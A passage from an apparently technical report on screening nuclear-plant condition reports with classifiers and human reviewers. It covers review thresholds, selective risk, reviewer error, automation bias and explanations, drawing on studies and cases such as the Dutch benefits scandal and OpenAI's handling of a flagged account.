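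A cut-off of 0.1% is lower than the share of reports that are significant at many plants. If 0.2% of a plant's reports are significant, the average report is too risky to dismiss, and a plant without a classifier should read them all. A classifier justifies dismissing reports only if it can identify a group that is much safer than average.

A plant can test for this without trusting the scores, by using how often reviewers found significant reports in each score band. In the invented audit described earlier, 0.5% of the sampled reports scoring between 0.10 and 0.50 were significant. Reviewers who read all 1,600 reports in that band would find about eight significant ones, or one per 200 reviews, so reading the band is worthwhile if the plant would do more than 200 reviews to avoid one miss. The 18,000 reports in the lowest band are harder to judge. The auditor found nothing significant in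 a sample of 1,000, but at 95% confidence this rules out only frequencies above 0.3%. If the plant would do up to 1,000 reviews to avoid one miss, it would have to read about 3,000 reports from the lowest band, and find none significant, before it had shown that the rest were not worth reading.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Lonkar considers a value that software has read from a financial document. If the value is correct with probability q, and a reviewed value is still wrong with probability r, review is worth its cost only when

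q < 1 − r − c ÷ L

With r at 1% and c ÷ L at 0.1%, people should check only values with more than a 1.1% chance of being wrong. This cut-off assumes that the error rate after review is the same for every document, which is plausible for a clerk who might mistype a correct amount. It does not suit the screening of condition reports, where it would mean dismissing the average report unread. The serious mistake in screening is to turn down a significant report, so a reviewer's chance of making it depends on how likely the report is to be significant. If reviewers miss a share m of the significant reports they read, the cut-off becomes c ÷ (L × (1 − m)). Reviewers who miss 15% would raise it from 0.1% to about 0.12%, so their mistakes are little reason to send them fewer reports.

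### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe what happens to the documents that no person reads:

coverage = documents decided automatically ÷ all documents

selective risk = wrong automatic decisions ÷ documents decided automatically

VERA-8B, for example, had a coverage of 83.2% and a selective risk of 1.94%. Each figure means little without the other, because a system can achieve a very low selective risk by deciding only the easiest cases.

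Even together, coverage and selective risk can be misleading when significant documents are rare. The plant in the invented audit dismissed 19,600 of its 20,000 reports, including an estimated eight significant ones. Its coverage of 98% and selective risk of about 0.04% look excellent, but its miss rate was 20%.

As Lonkar points out, a stricter threshold can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged, but it does not necessarily lower the risk of error in the remaining automatic decisions. Suppose a classifier decides 1,000 documents and gets ten wrong. If a stricter threshold leaves it only the 500 it is most confident about, and all ten errors are among them, the selective risk doubles from 1% to 2%. An organisation therefore has to measure the risk at several thresholds.

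Chatrath and colleagues summarise such measurements as the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, where lower is better. A classifier can do well on this measure just by being accurate overall, even if its scores are poor at identifying its mistakes, so they also report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct decision has a higher score than a wrong one.

### Two thresholds and a review budget

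Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, studied how to place both edges of the band when reviewers have limited time. Their system rejects documents below a lower threshold, accepts those at or above an upper one, and sends the rest to people. If each score p is a calibrated probability and the reviewers are perfect, then

expected misses = sum of p over the documents rejected automatically

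expected false alarms = sum of (1 − p) over the documents accepted automatically

The organisation decides how many documents people can read and looks for the pair of thresholds that gives the best result within that budget.

Muric and Minton simulated batches of 10,000 documents with 900 pairs of thresholds. They measured the results by F1, which combines misses and false alarms into one number:

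F1 = 2 × positives found ÷ (2 × positives found + misses + false alarms)

When the confidence scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of the documents allowed an F1 of about 0.93 at best, where 1 is perfect. Reviewing more documents raised F1 further, but by less and less. This is easy to see if both kinds of error are equally bad. Reviewing a document with a probability of 0.5 prevents half an error on average, while reviewing one at 0.05 prevents a twentieth of an error.

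In safety screening, diminishing returns are a poor reason to stop reviewing. If missing a positive report is as bad as doing 1,000 extra reviews, reading a report with a 0.01 probability of being positive is worth ten reviews on average, though it would hardly change F1. The simulations also differ greatly from conditions at a nuclear plant. With the weights that Muric and Minton give, about 35% of documents were positive even in the simulation with the lowest scores.

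Muric and Minton also tried the method on their own company's software for deciding whether two records refer to the same thing. The calculated F1 was above 0.985, with fewer than 3% of the pairs going to people. However, they had no correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated F1 from the scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. A wrong rejection with a score of 0.01 would count as only a hundredth of a miss, so an overconfident classifier would appear to perform better than a cautious one. They acknowledge this and present the test as a demonstration that the procedure runs on real scores.

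### Learning to defer

A fixed band takes no account of what the reviewers are good at. Engineers may be excellent at judging a leaking valve but no better than the classifier at judging a software fault. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a program both to classify documents and to decide which ones to hand over. Muric and Minton cite a 2020 method by Mozannar and Sontag that learns the two tasks together. Leaving aside the cost of a review, the program should hand over a document when

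probability that the reviewer is right > probability that the classifier is right

If the classifier is 70% likely to be right about a software fault and the reviewers are 65% likely, the program should keep the report, even though 70% is low. If the classifier is 90% likely to be right about a valve and the reviewers are 99% likely, the program should send them the report. A review band based on the classifier's confidence would instead send the reviewers the software report and keep the valve report.

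Later researchers extended the idea to several reviewers, so that an electrical fault could go to an electrical engineer. But Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding the best pair of a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method is both exact and fast on every large problem. Practical systems may have to use a good approximation.

A more basic problem for nuclear plants is that they usually have only their reviewers' decisions, which also serve as the correct answers. To learn where reviewers go wrong, the program needs an independent correct answer for the same reports. Without one, reviewers would appear to be right every time, and the only reason to let the program decide any report itself would be to save money. A plant would first have to pay other engineers to reread many old reports to get independent answers.

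### Errors outside the band

Human reviewers can catch the classifier's errors only in documents whose scores fall inside the review band. If a plant's staff read every report that scores above the cut-off, any significant report the classifier misses has scored below it and is therefore outside the band.

Such errors can be common in text classification. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, the review rule sent 36% of the questions to human reviewers under the baseline configuration. About a third of the labels that differed from the human coder's still scored 0.99 or more and escaped review, and the scale left hardly any room for a stricter rule.

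A classifier can also be confidently wrong because it received only part of a document. The tool that screened the veterans' contracts received only the start of each long contract, so nothing later in the text could have made its output less certain.

The size of the band is also unpredictable when the scores are uncalibrated, as the changing review loads in Yorke's experiment showed. After a vendor updates the model, a plant's reviewers could see their workload double or almost vanish overnight, even though the reports had not changed.

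A review band can also help some kinds of document and not others. Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 reports from a plant it knows well and 100 from a newly acquired one:

| Reports from | Errors before routing | Sent to people | Errors among those sent | Error rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plant | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 200 | 42 | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| New plant | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 | 1 | 29 of 90 (32%) |

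The overall error rate of the automatic decisions falls from 7.3% to 4.2%, but the rate for the new plant rises slightly. The classifier is confidently wrong about the new plant's reports, so few of these errors reach a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in five image and text datasets. Declining to decide uncertain cases improved average accuracy, but it could widen the gaps between groups and even lower accuracy for some. A plant should therefore measure selective risk separately for each site and each main type of equipment.

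### Errors that reviewers leave

The accuracy of the whole system depends on the people as well as the classifier. Chatrath and colleagues give the formula:

system accuracy = coverage × accuracy of automatic decisions + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of reviewers

Suppose a classifier decides 800 of 1,000 documents and gets 97% of them right. The other 200 go to reviewers who are right 85% of the time:

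| Decided by | Documents | Right | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 800 | 97% | 24 |
| Reviewers | 200 | 85% | 30 |
| Whole system | 1,000 | 94.6% | 54 |

The reviewers make more than half of the errors while reading a fifth of the documents, but they may still be well worth having. If the classifier had handled those 200 documents itself and got only 70% right, it would have made 60 errors on them, bringing the total to 84.

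But widening the band could make the system worse. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate on the next 200 documents. If these also go to the reviewers, they make 30 errors instead of the classifier's 10, and the total rises from 54 to 74. Muric and Minton's simulations could not show this effect because they assumed perfect reviewers. Reviewers would probably do better than 85% on these documents, since the classifier is more accurate on them too.

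The more common worry is that reviewers who are 95% accurate on ordinary work may be less accurate on the difficult documents that a review band selects. Chatrath and colleagues therefore warn that reviewers' accuracy can change with the threshold. They suggest calculating how accurate the reviewers must be for the whole system to meet its target. In the example, a target of 95% would require reviewers who are right 87% of the time, so a team at 85% would fall just short. An auditor could test reviewers against the required figure, but would have to allow for sampling error.

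At a nuclear plant, the errors compound in a different way, because a significant report has to get past both the classifier and the reviewers:

share of significant reports found = share the classifier passes on × share the reviewers recognise

If the classifier misses 2% of significant reports and the reviewers miss 15% of those they receive, the system finds 0.98 × 0.85, or about 83%. Out of 40 significant reports a year, it misses between six and seven. The classifier accounts for less than one of these, so a perfect classifier would still leave six. The vendor's 2% is only part of the plant's miss rate. Without a classifier, the same reviewers would also have missed about six, and possibly more if they got tired of reading 20,000 reports. EPRI's anecdotal figure of 1 to 2% human error suggests that real reviewers miss far fewer than 15%, but nobody has shown that it applies to the reports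 in a review band.

To find out, a plant has to record what its reviewers do. Lonkar recommends separate counts of the machine errors that reviewers correct, the machine errors they accept, the correct outputs they change needlessly, and the cases they pass on unresolved. The count of accepted errors matters most for safety, especially because some reviewers accept a classifier's wrong output too readily. It is also the hardest to obtain, because someone else has to check the documents that the reviewers approved.

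### When the queue outgrows the staff

Lonkar requires a threshold that keeps the system within its error limits without sending reviewers a larger share of documents than they can handle. If no threshold does both, the system does not qualify for automatic use, and the organisation should not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

Nobody can act on a significant report until someone reads it, and reviewers can easily fall behind. A team that can read 40 reports a day but receives 44 will have a backlog of 120 after 30 working days, and each new report will then wait three days. Delays can build up even when the team has some time to spare. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random reading times, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has about three reports waiting on average, and one who is busy 95% of the time has about 18.

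Raising the cut-off shortens the queue quickly, but it also gives less weight to a miss. If the plant moves a calibrated cut-off from 0.1% to 1%, it is acting as though a miss is as bad as 100 reviews instead of 1,000. This can be justified, because reviews take engineers away from other work, which may be more valuable during a busy period such as a refuelling shutdown. But the manager who makes the change should record it as a safety decision, because it is easy to mistake for a change to the software's settings.

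### The account OpenAI flagged in 2025

After a dangerous case reaches human reviewers, they still have to decide what to do about it, as OpenAI's handling of a ChatGPT account shows. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

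On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Two were family members at home and six were at the local school. The user, who was 18, then died by suicide.

OpenAI's criterion for contacting the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company maintains that it found no such planning at the time. The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the conversations a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that department took part in the decision or that public relations played any role. In the remarks Bond quotes, he did not address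 whether the investigators had made the recommendation. No court has decided between these accounts. OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn the police and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

The automated system flagged this account, and whether OpenAI referred it to the police then depended on the reviewers' threshold. OpenAI has since lowered that threshold. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company considers a referral, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. Neither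 the apology nor the new criterion proves that the reviewers misapplied the old one, or that a referral would have prevented the attack. Most people who write about violence never commit any, and each referral exposes someone's private conversations to the police. To judge whether the old threshold was reasonable, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts the reviewers had decided not to refer and what those users went on to do.

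Human review could not have corrected another error in this case. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return. According to the company, however, it discovered the shooter's second account only after the name became public, so its reviewers could not have considered that account before the attack.

Outsiders have had great difficulty checking any of this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September 2026, and the company challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a California judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret and allowed only narrow redactions. The logs will let people compare the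 conversations with OpenAI's criterion, but they will not necessarily show how the reviewers reached their decision. Any organisation therefore has reason to record why its reviewers turned down a flagged case.

### Review that does not depend on the score

A plant can guarantee that certain reports reach a person whatever their score. Exelon's neural network combines the report author's yes/no answers with the text score, so a harmless-sounding description might outweigh a "yes" to tampering. A fixed rule could send every report with a "yes" to tampering straight to a reviewer.

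Lonkar's argument against relying on averages supports such a rule. With any weighted average of several measures, one system can score higher than another while doing worse on the measure that matters most. He therefore sets a separate error limit for each critical category. A plant may see too few tampering reports to test such a limit, in which case it is safer for people to read them all. This may add little work. If 2% of 20,000 reports a year met the rule, people would read at most 400 more, which would be worthwhile if it prevented one miss a year that cost more than 400 reviews. However, the rule depends on the right box being ticked, and someone reporting a subtle fault may not realise that any box applies.

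A failed check, such as one on VERA-8B's quotations, is another reason to have a person review a report, even if the classification seems clear. A plant could also send reviewers any report that is too long for the model to read in full or that names equipment absent from the training data.

Random checks of dismissed reports can catch failures that nobody thought to write a rule for. A small sample will probably contain none of the few reports that were wrongly dismissed, but the checks are still valuable when the plant retrains its classifier. If people read only the high-scoring reports, they never correct a report that the classifier wrongly dismissed. The plant may then train the next version on that report as an example of an insignificant one, and that version will learn to dismiss similar reports.

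## How reviewers respond to a label or score with no explanation

Reviewers usually see the classifier's label with each report, and often a score. The calculations in the previous section assumed that reviewers have a fixed error rate, but seeing the label may change that rate. It may help a reviewer catch something they would have missed, or lead a careful reviewer to abandon a correct judgement.

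### An experiment with government documents

Governments have to check their records for sensitive content before releasing them. *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) tests whether a classifier's predictions help people do this. The task resembles screening condition reports, because in both, reviewers read free text to find the minority of documents that could do harm.

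The eight participants had a background in politics or international relations and knew the UK's Freedom of Information Act, but none was an expert sensitivity reviewer. All eight came from one university, according to a shorter account of the experiment, *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*. After training, each reviewed 60 real government documents in three batches of 20, looking for personal information and material that could damage international relations. Government experts had already judged five documents in each batch to be sensitive.

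Participants saw no predictions with one batch. With another, they saw predictions from a simulated classifier that caught three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the other 15. With the remaining batch, every prediction matched the experts' judgement. McDonald and colleagues measured results by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sensitive documents found and the share of ordinary documents correctly passed. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and the imperfect classifier scored 0.7.

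| Predictions shown | Sensitive documents found | Ordinary documents passed | Balanced accuracy | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 68.3% | 0.50 | 151 |
| Imperfect (0.7) | 57.5% | 80.0% | 0.69 | 260 |
| Perfect | 85.0% | 77.5% | 0.80 | 244 |

Balanced accuracy rose by 37.9% with the imperfect predictions and by 60.0% with the perfect ones. Reading speed, adjusted for differences between readers, rose by 72.2% and 61.6%, respectively.

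The gain in accuracy was large partly because participants did no better than chance on their own. With the imperfect predictions they scored 0.69, and the classifier alone would have scored 0.70, so on average the human check did not improve on the classifier's accuracy. This is the kind of result Green had in mind when asking agencies to show that oversight works.

The participants weren't simply copying the labels, since they rejected correct ones as well as wrong ones. Copying would have given them a perfect score on the last batch, where the classifier made no mistakes. Instead, between them, they passed 6 of the 40 sensitive documents it had flagged and marked 27 of the 120 ordinary documents as sensitive.

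More worryingly, the reviewers read about as fast with a classifier that was wrong on a quarter of the documents as with one that was never wrong. Nobody had told them how accurate either classifier was. A plant whose engineers speed up after it installs a classifier therefore shouldn't take this as evidence that the labels are accurate.

The interface also made "not sensitive" the easier answer. Participants had to write a short comment on every document, but they had to highlight sensitive passages only if they judged the document sensitive. It therefore took less work to accept a wrong "not sensitive" label than a wrong "sensitive" one, although missing a sensitive document is the much worse mistake in safety screening.

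An experiment with eight people can support only modest conclusions. All eight had higher balanced accuracy with the imperfect predictions than with none, which is fairly convincing evidence that labels helped these novices. But each condition seems to have used its own set of 20 documents, so some of the difference may come from one set being easier. With only five sensitive documents in a batch, a single difficult one could lower the share found by 20 percentage points. Because the participants were novices, the experiment also can't show how experts would respond.

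### Why reviewers might ignore a score

A panel above the document showed the label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, so participants saw the score before they started reading. McDonald and colleagues expected them to agree with the classifier more often when its confidence was higher.

Average agreement rose from low to medium to high confidence, and an overall test suggested that the three levels differed (p = 0.015), but no two levels differed significantly in pairwise comparisons. Each participant saw only 12 to 14 documents at each level, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. Confidence had no significant effect on reading speed.

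The participants had good reason to ignore the score. McDonald and colleagues had assigned the scores at random, and the study coordinator had then checked that they looked credible for the documents, so a high score was little or no evidence that the label was right. We can't infer anything from the result about how reviewers would treat an informative score.

The confidence scores were also hard to interpret. The low scores were below 0.35, but a classifier that chooses between two categories normally gives the chosen one a score of at least 0.5. A participant who saw the label "sensitive" with a confidence of 0.3 could reasonably have wondered whether it meant a weak yes or a probable no.

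People may also judge a system more by its record than by the number attached to each output. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the confidence score had minimal influence on people's trust in a model, while the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed mattered more. Relying on stated accuracy could mislead reviewers at a nuclear plant, where even a useless program can have a high stated accuracy. They would struggle to correct a false impression through experience, because they seldom learn whether a label was right.

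### When displayed confidence did help

People can use a score under better conditions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowdworkers to use eight facts from 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and years of education, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model also made a prediction for each person.

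After 20 practice cases, each worker answered 40 more and earned a small bonus for every correct final answer. In each case, workers answered first, then saw information about the model, and chose between their own answer and the model's. For half the workers, this information included how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these figures were calibrated.

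Workers who did not see the model's confidence relied on the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who did see it relied on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%, even when they could not see the model's prediction before deciding whether to hand over the case.

But their final answers were no more accurate. On these cases, the workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Cases that were hard for the workers tended to be hard for the model too. When the model's confidence was low, the workers' answers were no more accurate than its predictions, so rejecting those predictions didn't help. When its confidence was high, the workers usually agreed with it already. Even a reviewer who knows when to doubt a classifier needs information the classifier doesn't have to improve on its answers, such as an engineer's memory that the same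 pump failed last month.

The set-up differed from the archive experiment in almost every respect:

| | McDonald and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Documents averaging about 430 to 520 words per batch | Eight facts about a person |
| Relation of score to accuracy | Assigned at random | Calibrated |
| Form of score | Number between 0 and 1 | Times right out of ten |
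| Order | Label and score before the document | Own answer before the model's |
| Knowledge of accuracy | Not told | Feedback after every case |

The versions differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference mattered, but the random scores alone could explain the contrast. The more successful version also suggests how a plant might display a score. In the invented audit described earlier, a fifth of the reports that scored above 0.80 were significant. An engineer would learn more from "1 in 5 reports like this was significant" than from a confidence of 0.86.

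### Child-welfare staff who overrode wrong scores

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It can lead a reviewer to overlook a problem that the system did not flag (an omission error) or to act on a wrong recommendation (a commission error). Some people instead stop using a helpful tool after seeing it make mistakes, which is called algorithm aversion.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, looked for both kinds of error at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 without explanation. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

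The county later discovered a software fault that had miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, for instance by returning zeros for parts of a family's history. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the results with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of the calls marked as mandatory. They investigated 57% of the marked calls whose recalculated score would not have triggered the mark. This 57% is an upper limit on commission errors among those calls, because staff would have investigated some of the families without the mark. They investigated about 45% of all calls in the study.

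Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The outcomes largely supported these decisions, as more than half of the underestimated families they investigated in this range went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated.

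The study examined past decisions, so it can't establish what enabled staff to resist the wrong scores. The recalculated score is also only a prediction. The results are good evidence that staff could work around faulty data, but weaker evidence that they judged risk better than a working model would have.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give some plausible reasons for the staff's success. The staff could hear what the caller reported and look up the original records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired after its introduction might not do as well. A nuclear plant could face the same problem once its experienced screeners retire.

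Conditions at a plant may be less favourable in other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance, and both are common during a refuelling shutdown. Some research on automation bias concerns managing faults in a thermal-hydraulic system, which is closer to a reactor than a hotline is. However, holding people accountable for their decisions has reduced the bias.

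The most important difference is that the hotline's staff considered every call, and they investigated about 30% of those with the lowest displayed scores. If a plant dismisses low-scoring reports unread, its engineers cannot correct scores that are too low, which is the kind of mistake the hotline's staff corrected best.

### Dutch benefit claims flagged without a reason

Between April 2013 and November 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits a person should check. The finance ministry told parliament in a letter that the model gave each new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1 every month (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications, and the number they checked depended on how many staff were available.

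Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials received no information about why an application had a high score. The ministry's letter confirms this and adds that the officials did not know the score either. The Dutch case therefore involves an unexplained selection and can't show how people respond to a displayed score.

Hiding a score such as 0.97 prevents it from swaying officials. But an official who knows how the applications are selected still knows that every one in the pile is among the most suspicious, and can't tell without the reasons whether the suspicion is justified.

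The Dutch childcare benefits model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials who checked flagged applications could not see this, so they could not discount it. The authorities removed the indicator in October 2018, after its predictive value had faded. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for several violations, including the use of nationality in the model.

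While an official checked a family's application, the authorities withheld the new benefit or the requested increase, sometimes for months. They also wrongly cut some families' benefits because they had failed to record documents properly. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The rules were also partly to blame. Under them, something as small as a missing signature could cost a family all the benefits it had received, so even a well-informed official could have done great harm by applying them. Amnesty International does not blame everything on the missing reasons or the model either. Neither account measures how often officials would have decided differently if they had known why the model selected an application.

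The authorities also trained the model on the officials' decisions, as examples of correct and incorrect applications. If officials were quicker to find fault with an application because the model had selected it, the next version would have learned from decisions affected by that suspicion. The training examples also included some randomly selected applications, which may have limited the effect.

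Reviewers can be given a reason only if somebody has recorded one. In a letter about the selection tools the tax office was using more recently, the AP (2025) expressed serious concerns because the justification for the selection criteria was based on general experience or undocumented for more than half of the tools.

### Anchoring on a language model's suggestion

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Language models have made this a more practical concern, because an organisation can now get a plausible label for almost any document and ask people only to check it.

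Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied this with 410 crowdworkers. The workers read quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston and chose the themes that applied, such as vaccine hesitancy or the cost of housing. Some worked without help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Five workers labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

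The suggestions did not save time. On the New York quotations, workers took an average of 54 seconds without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were may account for some of the increase. This evidence is newer than the archive experiment and comes from actual language models and many more people, so a plant should not count on suggestions to make reading faster. The workers did feel more confident in their answers with suggestions.

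The workers also adopted the language model's suggestions to a large extent. Schroeder and colleagues then tested the model against the workers' labels, treating those labels as the correct answers. The model scored significantly better when the workers had seen its suggestions, although its own labels had not changed.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a quotation expresses vaccine hesitancy, so adopting a suggestion is not necessarily a mistake. The workers did about equally well with and without suggestions on check questions that had a widely agreed answer, so they may have accepted plausible suggestions without becoming careless.

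In an audit, however, the same behaviour would hide errors. Suppose a classifier misses 8 of 40 significant reports, a miss rate of 20%. If the auditors can see its labels and accept half of those mistakes, they will count 36 significant reports and 4 misses, and will measure a miss rate of 11% without knowing that it is too low.

### Rare reports in a long queue

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Psychologists know this effect mainly from visual tasks, such as searching luggage for weapons. It could well affect an engineer who reads hundreds of ordinary reports for each significant one, but the archive experiment did not test it, because a quarter of the documents were sensitive. Even at that rate, participants without predictions missed 27 of 40 sensitive documents, so rarity was not the only difficulty.

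People overlook things in long runs of routine labelling. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which annotators labelled more than 10,000 pieces of text for attributes of the speaker. An expert later reviewed cases where the annotators and a language model disagreed. In several, the model had identified a clue the annotators had missed. One was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian.

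A classifier may reduce this problem by giving reviewers a set of reports in which significant ones are less rare. In the invented audit, a plant had 20,000 reports a year, of which about 40, or one in 500, were significant. Of the 400 reports that scored above 0.50, 32 were significant, or about one in 12. If rarity makes people less attentive, reviewers should do better on those 400 than they would on all 20,000.

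Widening the review band reduces this benefit. If reviewers also read the 1,600 reports that scored between 0.10 and 0.50, about one in 50 of all the reports they read will be significant, and they may become less attentive. This is a weak argument against the wider band, because the added reports include an estimated eight significant ones, and finding some of those is better than finding none.

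The plant could measure the effect by adding known significant reports to the queue, as it might do to test the classifier. It would have to add only a few to learn how reviewers perform on an ordinary day, because each added report makes significant ones less rare.

### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers are less exposed to anchoring if they record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes a recent example. In August 2026, OWASP, a software security organisation, published a new expert ranking of the main risks in applications built on language models. To compare that ranking with real incidents, Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories.

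A human reviewer then labelled 1,200 incidents. For each one, the reviewer chose a category from the text alone, revealed the three models' votes, and made a final decision. Combining these decisions with other checks, Lambros and Wilson estimated that the models' labels were right 93% of the time in the best categories but only 13% in the worst. A reviewer who mostly copied the models would be unlikely to produce a figure as low as 13%. But nobody labelled the same incidents with the votes visible from the start, so the exercise does not show how much hiding them at first helped.

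The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* and the crowdworkers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also judged first. The crowdworkers still switched to the model's answer in some cases, so judging first does not prevent people from deferring to a machine. Its more certain benefit is a record of both judgements. If an engineer calls a report significant, then changes the answer after seeing a score of 0.03, a colleague can recheck that report. Over a year, the plant can count how often such changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

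The engineer has to read every report without help, so the plant loses any time the label might have saved. The plant may therefore prefer to use the procedure only on a random sample of reports and on every report it labels for an audit.

Hiding the label also achieves less if the queue contains only flagged reports, because reviewers then know that everything they read was flagged, as in the Dutch case. The plant could mix in randomly chosen unflagged reports without marking which are which. If it added 400 of these to the 400 flagged reports in the invented audit, it would also get a yearly check of the unflagged reports. But the engineers would have twice as much to read, and the share of significant reports in their queue would fall from 8% to about 4%.

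## How reviewers respond when the output is explained

Many review systems attach an explanation to each label, such as highlighted words, a quoted passage or a written reason. Designers hope these explanations will help reviewers spot wrong labels, but they can also make wrong labels more convincing. This increases overreliance, where reviewers accept wrong outputs they could have caught. Average accuracy can't separate the two effects, because either can raise it if the machine is usually right. The most useful experiments therefore report people's responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

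### Highlighted words

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) asked crowdworkers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A simple classifier got 87% of these reviews right. In some conditions, the workers also saw the ten words with the most weight in its decision, with darker shading for greater weight. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each.

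| Shown with the review | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the machine is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The highlights seem to have helped a great deal, but they may not have helped anyone tell a right label from a wrong one. Workers who saw them followed the label 78.7% of the time. If they had done so equally often for right and wrong labels, their accuracy would have been about 71% (0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213), close to the 72.5% they achieved. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, workers followed the label 73.4% of the time, still significantly more often than when they saw the label alone.

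Agreeing with the machine more often improves people's accuracy when the machine is much more accurate than they are, as it was here. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as crowdworkers. Participants either classified 50 reviews, of beer or of books, as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a US exam that tests logical reasoning. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT. Each condition had about 100 people.

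On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights explained that answer. No form of explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. This was partly because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right, but less accurate when it was wrong on a beer review or an LSAT question. Highlights picked by a researcher did no better than the automatic ones.

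Book reviews were an exception, since highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people who judged these reviews without the AI got them right, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have stopped trusting the AI. Engineers who screen condition reports rarely get that feedback.

### Passages in legal review and moderation

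In legal discovery, a single relevant passage is enough to make a document relevant. *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) therefore proposes showing lawyers the passage behind a classifier's prediction, so they can check the prediction without reading the whole document. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) describes software that cuts a document into short overlapping snippets, has the classifier score each one, and uses the highest-scoring snippet as the explanation. A variant removes each snippet in turn and scores the remaining text.

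A classifier trained on passages that people have marked works better than one trained on whole documents. But marking a passage takes a reviewer longer than labelling the document, according to *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review* (2023), which looks for ways to find training passages automatically.

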